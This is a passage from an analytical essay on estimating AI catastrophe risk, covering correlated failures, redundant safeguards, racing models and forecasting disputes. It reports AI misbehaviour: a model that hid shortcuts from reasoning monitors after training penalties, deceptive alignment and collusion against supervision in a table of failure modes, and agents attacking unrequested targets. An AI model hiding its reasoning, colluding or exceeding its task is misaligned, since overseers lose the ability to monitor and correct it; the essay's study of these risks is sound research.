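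This is less reassuring for a forecaster of AI catastrophe, because the joint event may itself have a probability of only a few percent. In one of Frey and McNeil's four models, the shared default probability varies smoothly, following a beta distribution. Applied to the six premises, with the same probabilities and correlation as the 5% example, this model gives a 0.44% chance that all are true. The 5% example, which has two sharply different groups of worlds, gives 2.7%, about six times as much.

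### How selecting cases changes a correlation

Even if evidence from dangerous conditions became available, comparing its correlations with ordinary ones could mislead. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, worked out what happens when x and y follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ and an analyst keeps only cases where x falls in some range A. The correlation in that subsample is

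ρ_A = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × Var(x) / Var(x | A))

Here Var(x) is the variance of x across all cases and Var(x | A) is its variance in the selected ones. The correlation rises if the selection spreads x out and falls if it leaves x in a narrow range, because most of the remaining variation in y is then unrelated to x.

Selecting cases by their value of x can change the correlation between x and y even when the relationship between them stays the same. Suppose the overall correlation is 0.5. Keeping only the most extreme 10% of cases, half from each end, makes the variance of x about 4.4 times as large and raises the correlation to 0.77. Keeping only the highest 10% cuts the variance to about a sixth of its original value and lowers the correlation to 0.23.

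Boyer and colleagues found the same pattern in daily movements of the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar from 1991 to 1998. The correlation was 0.73 on the tenth of days when the mark's movements were most extreme and 0.39 on the others, but both figures were within the range that a constant correlation would produce. In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, Forbes and Rigobon (1999) tested whether Hong Kong's stock market became more closely linked to 27 others after it crashed in October 1997. The raw correlations rose significantly for 15 countries, but after a correction for the larger price swings, only Italy's did.

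The correction works only under certain assumptions, as Forbes and Rigobon (2002) note in the published version. The main ones are that the markets don't affect each other in both directions and that no unobserved shock moves them all. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia, in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, used a more general test on the same crash and found contagion in 5 of 17 countries. A hidden common cause of AI catastrophe would be the kind of shock that the correction assumes is absent, so anyone who suspects one can't simply apply the correction to AI.

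Choosing worlds where alignment is unusually hard is like keeping only the highest 10% of values, so the correlation between difficulty and anything else would probably be weaker there even if the underlying dependence were unchanged. A low correlation among these worlds would therefore not show that the premises had become independent, and a high one would be more surprising. If we also include worlds that are dangerous because of fast progress or racing, collider bias can distort the correlation further.

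Boyer and colleagues recommend starting with a model that allows for both quiet and turbulent periods, and estimating its parameters before testing whether correlations differ between the two. A forecaster can write down a similar model for ordinary and dangerous worlds, but has no observations of dangerous worlds from which to estimate their parameters.

### Premises that are true or false and often probable

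One can reasonably object to using tail dependence here, because the coefficient describes a limit as values become increasingly extreme, whereas a premise about AI is either true or false and may be quite likely. Carlsmith's probabilities, for instance, range from 40% to 95%.

Credit models offer a way to connect the two. Frey and McNeil describe models in which a company defaults when a hidden quantity, such as the value of its assets, falls below a threshold. The probability that a group of companies all default is then the copula of those hidden quantities, evaluated at the companies' separate default probabilities:

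P(all k default) = C(p₁, …, pₖ)

We can treat AI premises similarly, with the direction reversed. Alignment Difficulty is true if the underlying difficulty exceeds some level, and Power-Seeking if the damage exceeds a trillion dollars. Limit theorems apply to these severities, but whether two premises are true together depends on the copula at the actual thresholds, which may be far from the tail.

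So the objection is right that the tail coefficient may be irrelevant for probable premises. When each premise has a 50% chance of being true, the Gaussian and t copulas give exactly the same probability that all of them are true, as the first row of the table shows. For six such premises, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of severities, that probability is 1 in 7.

But multiplying would give 1 in 64, which is still too low by a factor of nine, even though the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. The objection therefore removes one explanation for the error but doesn't show that the error is small. Tail dependence matters again if a premise requires a rare severity, or if the question is how often very hard alignment and very intense racing occur in the same world.

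### Why a critic must name the cause

Another objection is that the same argument could be made against multiplying the probabilities of any two events. Suppose an engineer multiplies the chance that a meteorite hits a power station by the chance that the backup generator is out of order that day. A critic could reply that the two might be linked in worlds nobody has observed. That possibility gives the engineer no reason to change the estimate, because the link might just as easily be negative.

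A critic of an AI risk estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of its premises has to name a common cause, identify the premises it affects, and explain why it would change their probabilities. Without that explanation, the critic has given no reason to expect the cause to make the premises dependent. Ideally the critic would also estimate how likely the cause is and how probable each premise is with and without it.

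The size of the correction also depends on how many premises the cause affects. When it raises all six in the 5% example, the true probability is 158 times the product of the six separate probabilities. If it raised only three, and the other three had a 23.5% chance in every world, the ratio would be 3.4. If the cause is fast progress, for example, there is no obvious reason to change Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise, which is mainly a judgement about what would be lost if humanity lost power.

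People who multiply the premises' probabilities are also making a claim about unobserved worlds, and a lack of correlation in ordinary ones does little to support it. A forecaster who treats alignment difficulty and the chance of regaining control as independent needs to explain why they have separate causes, as the engineer can for meteorites and generator faults.

If neither side has a measure of the dependence between the premises, the Fréchet bounds still show how far off an estimate that assumes independence could be. For six premises with a 23.5% chance each, the probability that all six are true could be anywhere from 0% to 23.5%. Multiplying the chances gives 0.017%, which could be too high by at most 0.017 percentage points but too low by more than 23. This doesn't show that the estimate is too low, since the bounds alone don't make any part of the range more likely than another.

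### What present systems and institutions can teach

All of our evidence comes from one world. Researchers can compare thousands of AI models and many companies, but some possible common causes are the same for all of them. If alignment is fundamentally hard, it is hard for every developer, so its difficulty creates no correlation among developers. The dependence appears only when a forecaster compares this world with other possible worlds, which no data set contains.

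Present systems can still provide evidence about which kind of world this is. If a training method fails the same way across many models, that is a reason to think alignment is hard, even if the uniform failure leaves no correlation to measure. In the 5% example, evidence that raised the probability of a dangerous world from 5% to 10% would raise the probability of catastrophe from 2.7% to 5.3%.

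Experiments can also show how a cause works. Researchers could train models to hide their aims to different degrees, then measure how often each of two safeguards misses the hidden aims. If both miss them more often as the models get better at hiding, the researchers have found a common cause and can estimate its effect on each safeguard. They can also test for direct coupling by holding the degree of concealment fixed and checking whether one safeguard's failure makes the other more likely to fail. The results would apply most directly to models like those tested, and a forecaster would need a further argument to extend them to much more capable systems.

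Evidence about institutions has a similar limit. A company's records might show that it shortens safety testing when a rival is about to release a model. That would be good evidence that racing affects the premises about deployment, and several such cases might show how quickly testing shrinks as competition increases. But these cases would not show whether managers under far greater pressure would keep cutting tests or eventually refuse.

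Some shared weaknesses are visible before anything fails. An auditor can check whether several developers use the same training method, hire the same outside testers or rely on one government agency to stop a dangerous release. A forecaster can learn from these facts which safeguards could fail together, but not how likely they are to do so. For instance, public records list an agency's legal powers but don't show whether it would be willing to use them against a leading company in the middle of an international race.

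## Hard alignment as a shared cause of failure

Alignment is hard in a world if the available methods often leave AI systems with unintended aims and those faults are difficult to find and repair. When alignment is hard, ordinary training and later fixes are both more likely to fail, tests are more likely to miss the fault, and the developer is more likely to deploy a flawed system.

All four could stem from a single weakness. Training rewards behaviour, and many motives can produce the same behaviour. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes an example from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might end up wanting smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Developers who tried to correct it by rewarding better painting would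 face the same ambiguity, and testers who watched it paint would see nothing wrong.

Among Carlsmith's premises, hard alignment mainly raises the probabilities of Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. It probably makes Disempowerment more likely too, because people would be trying to regain control of systems they don't know how to correct. It hardly changes the probabilities of Possibility and Catastrophe. Carlsmith gave Alignment Difficulty only 40% partly because he expected testing to expose many problems, and that reason is weakest in the worlds where faults are hardest to find.

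But hard alignment makes the four failures likely to occur together only if the faults tend to stay hidden. If training usually produced systems that misbehaved in obvious ways, testers would notice and few customers would want them, so hard alignment would make deployment less likely.

### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Software engineers met a similar problem when they tried to make programs reliable through duplication. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two programs fail together on only one input in a million.

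Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic even when the teams have no influence on one another. Their model considers all the programs that teams might write, and lets θ(x) be the proportion that would fail on input x. On any particular input, two programs picked at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

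P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the product of the two overall failure rates, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The formula is the covariance identity again, with θ in both places. Since a variance can't be negative, multiplying the failure rates never overstates the chance of a joint failure in this model, and it is exactly right only if every input is equally difficult.

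Assuming that programs fail independently can be badly wrong even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the worst inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 100. If failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000.

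To apply the model to AI, we can replace inputs with possible worlds and programs with safeguards, so that θ is the chance that a safeguard fails given how hard alignment is. Suppose each safeguard has a 0.1 chance of failing in 90% of worlds and a 0.9 chance in the other 10%. Its overall chance of failing is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

and the chance that two such safeguards both fail is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

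If the safeguards failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.032 (0.18 × 0.18). Here the probability is 0.09, so a safeguard that fails 18% of the time overall fails 50% of the time once another has failed (0.09 ÷ 0.18). As in the 5% example, the first failure matters only as evidence, because it raises the chance that alignment is hard from 10% to 50%.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps little. If two had failed, a third would fail 82% of the time. With ten safeguards, the chance that all fail would still be about 3.5%, while multiplying their individual failure rates would give roughly 1 in 28 million.

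These figures assume that one working safeguard is enough. Eckhardt and Lee found that majority voting can do worse than a single program, because on inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. In the example's hard worlds, a majority vote of three AI monitors would be wrong 97% of the time, versus 90% for a single monitor. Developers can avoid this by letting any one monitor block a release, though this causes more false alarms.

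Adding a different kind of safeguard helps more than adding another copy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews an extension of the model in which teams have to use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Even zero covariance can justify choosing a second safeguard that fails more often overall. In the AI example, pairing the original safeguard with one that failed 40% of the time in every world would give a joint failure chance of 7.2%. Pairing it with one that fails only 18% of the time overall, but is weak in the same worlds, gives 9%.

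### Testing independence with real programs

Engineers can check the software version of the model by running the same programs on a million inputs and counting the joint failures. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, did this with 27 programs by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked alone on a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each faced a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

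Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and checked the results against those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-research blog The Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently, so joint failures were about ten times as common as multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

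About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but computer rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in either of two arrangements. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification. All the common faults they analysed appeared at both universities, as one would expect if the cause was the problem itself rather than shared teaching.

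Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a replication that supports the main finding. AI coding agents from several companies were given the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the screening. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million test cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

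Both experiments also show that safeguards with correlated failures can be well worth having. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three programs from the 1986 experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. In the replication, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

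The tenfold and fourfold excesses are weak evidence about the size of the effect in AI, because they come from short programs that almost always worked. But the mechanism carries over. People, and now AI models, made the same mistakes without communicating because the same parts of the task were difficult. AI developers are hardly more independent of one another than those students were, since many of them rely on similar training methods.

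### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) used argument to assess which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Nobody can observe repeated catastrophes to measure which techniques fail together.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
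- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets the ratings from another AI system, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

The others are further from current practice or work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alter those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger one.

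The table sets out Dung and Mai's ratings.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| High safety tax | Developers can't or won't pay the cost of making a system safe | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | A technique that worked on weaker systems stops working | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
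| Early deceptive alignment | Systems learn early in training to pretend to share people's goals | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| Collusion | AI systems cooperate against checks in which one supervises another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Emergent misalignment | Narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
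| Evaluation as hard as the task | Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Dangerous generalisation | Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven weaknesses, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, which makes it the best candidate in the table for a common cause of failure. If it occurred in 10% of worlds and raised each technique's chance of failing from 0.1 to 0.9, this would give the 18% and 50% in the earlier example.

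Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses shared by techniques with a low safety tax. But their own safety tax is high, so a developer in a race has a strong reason not to use them. If the low-tax techniques fail together, developers are therefore least likely to use the alternatives that are most likely to work.

The ratings for debate and representation engineering are somewhat more encouraging, because only one condition, dangerous generalisation, threatens both. Representation engineering resists the other four conditions that could defeat debate, and debate resists early deceptive alignment, the only other condition that could defeat representation engineering. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, though they note that nobody has yet built debate into a highly capable general system.

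The table doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so the same mark could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, or whether the conditions tend to occur together, as early deception and dangerous generalisation might well do. A shared weakness also may not cause failures at the same time. The cosine mistake in the 1986 experiment made four programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but caused joint failures on only eight cases.

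The individual ratings are also debatable. Iterated amplification is rated in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but the accompanying discussion describes it as possibly prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and regulation, so their ratings are evidence about whether training and its fixes fail together, but little evidence about whether tests would catch the failure. The table is good enough evidence to put the burden of proof on anyone who multiplies failure rates for the three cheap techniques, but it can't be used to calculate their joint failure rate.

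### A correction that weakened another safeguard

In the Eckhardt and Lee model, safeguards are independent once we know how hard the problem is, but real corrections can also interfere with one another. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its safety work, describes an example from a training run. Developers penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too, the text it produced while working towards an answer.

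Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen only the decrease. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This is direct coupling rather than a level shift, because the correction itself made monitoring less reliable. Dung and Mai raise a related worry that representation engineering could train a system to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest. Where this happens, adding the variance to the multiplied estimate still understates the chance of joint failure.

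The case concerns one training run and a fairly minor kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how often corrections backfire. Encouragingly, Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts, so some other check was still working. A developer who knows about this kind of coupling can also try to avoid it, whereas a level shift remains however carefully the developer arranges the safeguards.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

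This kind of dependence is at issue in a public dispute over one estimate of AI risk. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He reached that figure by multiplying probabilities across five stages, each of which might prevent the disaster.

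| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| Enough ordinary training produces aligned systems by default | 70% | 0.3 | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods solve alignment | 70% | 0.3 | 8.1% |
| People shut the systems down after near misses | 60% | 0.4 | 3.2% |
| Superintelligent AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 | 2.6% |

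Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy. His most specific objection is to the two 0.3s. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed to produce aligned systems. But Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage include directing a system's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. Harms objects that these are largely the methods assumed to have failed, so Bentham's Bulldog counts the same evidence twice.

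He similarly argues that finding signs of a plot in a model's reasoning doesn't make the system aligned. The discovery might frighten people into stopping, but the estimate already accounts for that possibility at other stages.

Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated part of this. He knew of the fallacy and wrote in the original review, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He argued that solving alignment still seems reasonably likely even if systems are misaligned by default. He contrasted this with a well-known staged argument about Donald Trump's chances, in which a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very probably pass the rest.

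That reply answers anyone who accuses him of multiplying unconditional probabilities. As with Carlsmith's estimate, the product needs no correction if the figures are conditional. Bentham's Bulldog might, for example, think that later methods would fail in only 15% of all worlds, and have doubled that to 30% to allow for the condition. But the reply doesn't answer Harms, who complains that the reasons given for the 70% don't seem to properly account for the condition.

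The Eckhardt and Lee formula gives an idea of what taking it seriously could mean. Suppose that alignment is hard in a quarter of worlds, and that ordinary training and later methods each have an 82% chance of failing there and a 13% chance elsewhere. Each then fails about 30% of the time overall. Once ordinary training has failed, however, later methods fail about 60% of the time. Changing only that factor has the following effect:

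- With 0.3, the total is 2.6%.
- With 0.6, it is 5.2%.
- With 0.9, it is 7.8%.

Harms also suggests merging the two stages, each given a 70% chance of success, into a single 91% chance that some alignment method works. This leaves the product unchanged, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, but it makes the claim easier to judge. A reader who would accept 70% for each stage might well hesitate to accept 91% overall. He points out that success at the later stage requires researchers to find a solution in time and developers to use it in every system that matters.

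How much of the optimism is still justified depends on what "ordinary training" covers. Harms took it to mean RLHF in the narrow sense. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had defined misalignment by default in terms of "roughly the methods we're currently using". Harms conceded that, if so, much of his case against alignment by default might fail. But the broader definition makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage covers most of what companies do now, its failure rules out more of the methods that could have made the third succeed.

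Some of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons still hold, because they don't simply repeat the training that failed. He suggests training lie detectors on models that have learned to deceive, tricking a system into thinking it has access to the real world to see what it does, and using AI systems to help with alignment research. Hard alignment would still weaken several of these, since a detector or an AI researcher is another system that somebody has to train and check. He also proposes keeping reinforcement learning away from a model's written reasoning to keep it honest, but Google's accidental penalty shows that a developer can intend to do this and fail.

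On balance, Harms's criticism justifies a figure above 0.3, and 0.6 seems easier to defend than 0.9, because 0.9 would mean that the newer methods add almost nothing. Even if they were certain to fail, the total would rise only to 8.6%, as long as the other four factors stayed the same. But hard alignment might also keep faults hidden until a system is too powerful to stop, in which case the 0.4 for a failed shutdown is too low too.

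## Fast progress and racing as shared causes

A hidden fault does little harm if developers find it while the system is still weak enough to stop. Faster AI progress gives them less time to find it, and a rival's upcoming release can make them look less carefully. Fast progress and racing can therefore each change the probability of several premises at once.

### What fast progress changes

Fast progress brings powerful systems sooner, which makes Carlsmith's Possibility premise more likely to hold by any given date. This matters a lot for a forecast that ends in 2030 but much less for one that ends in 2070, since even gradual progress might produce them by then.

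Fast progress also leaves less time to find and fix faults. For example, when Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it reported that quick tests could no longer show that its models had too little knowledge of biology to be dangerous. The company had therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

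The same delay widens the gap between the systems developers have tested and the ones they deploy. Suppose a study takes three months. If the pace of progress doubles, the newest model at the end of the study will be ahead of the tested one by what used to be six months of progress. A training method that kept the older model honest may fail on the newer one, and testers will not have had time to check. This makes both Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking more likely.

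Disempowerment becomes more likely too, because AI systems improve while the people who would have to stop them stay much the same. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no worse in its aims, could take over the entire internet. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

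### How much of AI research AI now does

The main reason to expect fast progress is that AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, although the company's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this figure overstates the productivity gain.

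Better evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

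The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than open-ended work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

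1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become more productive by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
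3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a 12-fold gain. The close match is reassuring but not strong confirmation, since Cotra says substantially more or less is plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the company's own measurements and describes its coding agents' performance as uneven.

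These findings raise a forecaster's probability of fast worlds, and so the separate probability of each premise that speed affects. A doubled pace is now fairly likely, but it's still unclear whether the acceleration will compound. Progress could go far beyond a doubling if better models keep speeding up the researchers who build them, or it could level off if ideas become harder to find as quickly as research speeds up. Several premises are more likely if the acceleration compounds, so speed remains a source of dependence between them until the forecaster knows whether it will.

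### Whether safety research can keep up

AI may also speed up safety research, which would weaken or even reverse this link. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that is careless or malicious. A Winsome Marketing blog summary of Anthropic's report on self-improvement describes an early case from April 2026, in which Claude carried out an open-ended AI safety project, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without human instructions at each step.

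If AI sped up every part of safety work as much as it speeds up capabilities, developers could do the same work in fewer months. But some of the work is waiting. Suppose a safety problem used to take 12 months to solve, with six months of research and six of waiting for trial results, outside reviewers and government decisions. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the total falls to 6.6 months. If capabilities also improve twice as fast, the time available falls from 12 months to six, and the solution arrives too late. With nine months of research and three of waiting, the total would be 3.9 months, and the solution would arrive about two months early.

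Capability research also faces delays. In Cotra's calculation, making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of progress, largely because experiments need computing power. So the comparison depends on whether capability or safety work is delayed longer. Institutions probably delay safety work more than capability research. Anthropic says governments have acted slowly on AI safety despite three years of rapid advances.

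The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, earlier fast progress may have helped safety research by giving it something to study, while fast progress from now on is more likely to hurt it.

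AI systems that do research are also useful for safety only if people can trust their results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, developers consider whether the systems have manipulated the key evidence. This precaution is manageable when alignment is easy, and fast AI progress may then bring fast safety progress. But when alignment is hard, developers have less reason to trust the extra help they get from AI. Evidence from ordinary worlds could therefore show that speed does no harm on balance, even if it does great harm in dangerous worlds.

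### What racing changes

An extra month of testing always takes staff time, but a developer in a race may also lose customers, investors or the lead. It therefore has a reason to test less, deploy systems it has doubts about, and avoid techniques with a high safety tax. Avoiding those techniques matters because, in Dung and Mai's ratings, the techniques with a low safety tax shared the most weaknesses.

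People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. It still treats racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would take time and resources from alignment research and encourage secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

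A behavioural experiment offers some evidence that competition itself has this effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a private risk with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk alone did not explain unsafe choices, which could also result from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Choices in a laboratory game are a poor guide to how much testing a company would cut. Participants also bore the risk themselves, whereas a company that risks an AI catastrophe imposes most of the danger on other people.

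### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The best-known formal model of such a race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

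Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Differences in skill mostly decide the race when the other important quantity, µ, is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen safety s, and one team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the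 chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

s × e / µ = 1 / n

The equilibrium safety level is therefore µ/(en), or 1 if that fraction is more than 1. The chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.

The danger rises with more teams or more enmity and falls when skill matters more. As µ approaches 0, the teams take no precautions at all. The table shows results from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* for four cases, including versions in which teams know their own capability or everyone's.

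| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Role of skill (µ) | Disaster if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous.

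A later model partly changes this result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning by more. States that learn about a rival may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In this model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

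Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state that is behind in a race would deploy a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the lagging state isn't very capable, it holds back unless it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with highly adversarial rivalries. Knowing that developers are racing therefore does little to predict how much risk they will take, unless we also know how hostile they are and how close the race is.

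None of these models can supply probabilities for AI. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first AI settles everything and that precautions trade off directly against speed. What it offers is a mechanism, and one can extend that mechanism to hard alignment. If alignment is hard, precautions cost more and a team gains more by dropping them, which corresponds to a lower µ. Take two teams that know no one's capability. Let µ be 2 where alignment is easy and 0.5 where it is hard, and let enmity be 0.25 in a mild race and 1 in an intense one. The formula then gives the following chances of disaster:

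- easy alignment, mild race: 0%
- easy alignment, intense race: 0%
- hard alignment, mild race: 0%
- hard alignment, intense race: 75%

These values make the pattern unusually stark, but they show how two conditions can each be harmless alone and dangerous together.

### When hard alignment and racing combine

A less extreme invented example shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose alignment is hard in 10% of worlds and half of all worlds have a race, independently of how hard alignment is. "Failure" stands for any single premise, such as a developer deploying a badly flawed system. The chance of failure is 1% in easy worlds with or without a race, 20% in hard worlds without a race, and 80% in hard worlds with one.

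| Alignment | Race | Share of worlds | Chance of failure | Failures as a share of all worlds | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 45% | 1% | 0.45% | 7.6% |
| Easy | Yes | 45% | 1% | 0.45% | 7.6% |
| Hard | No | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 16.9% |
| Hard | Yes | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 67.8% |

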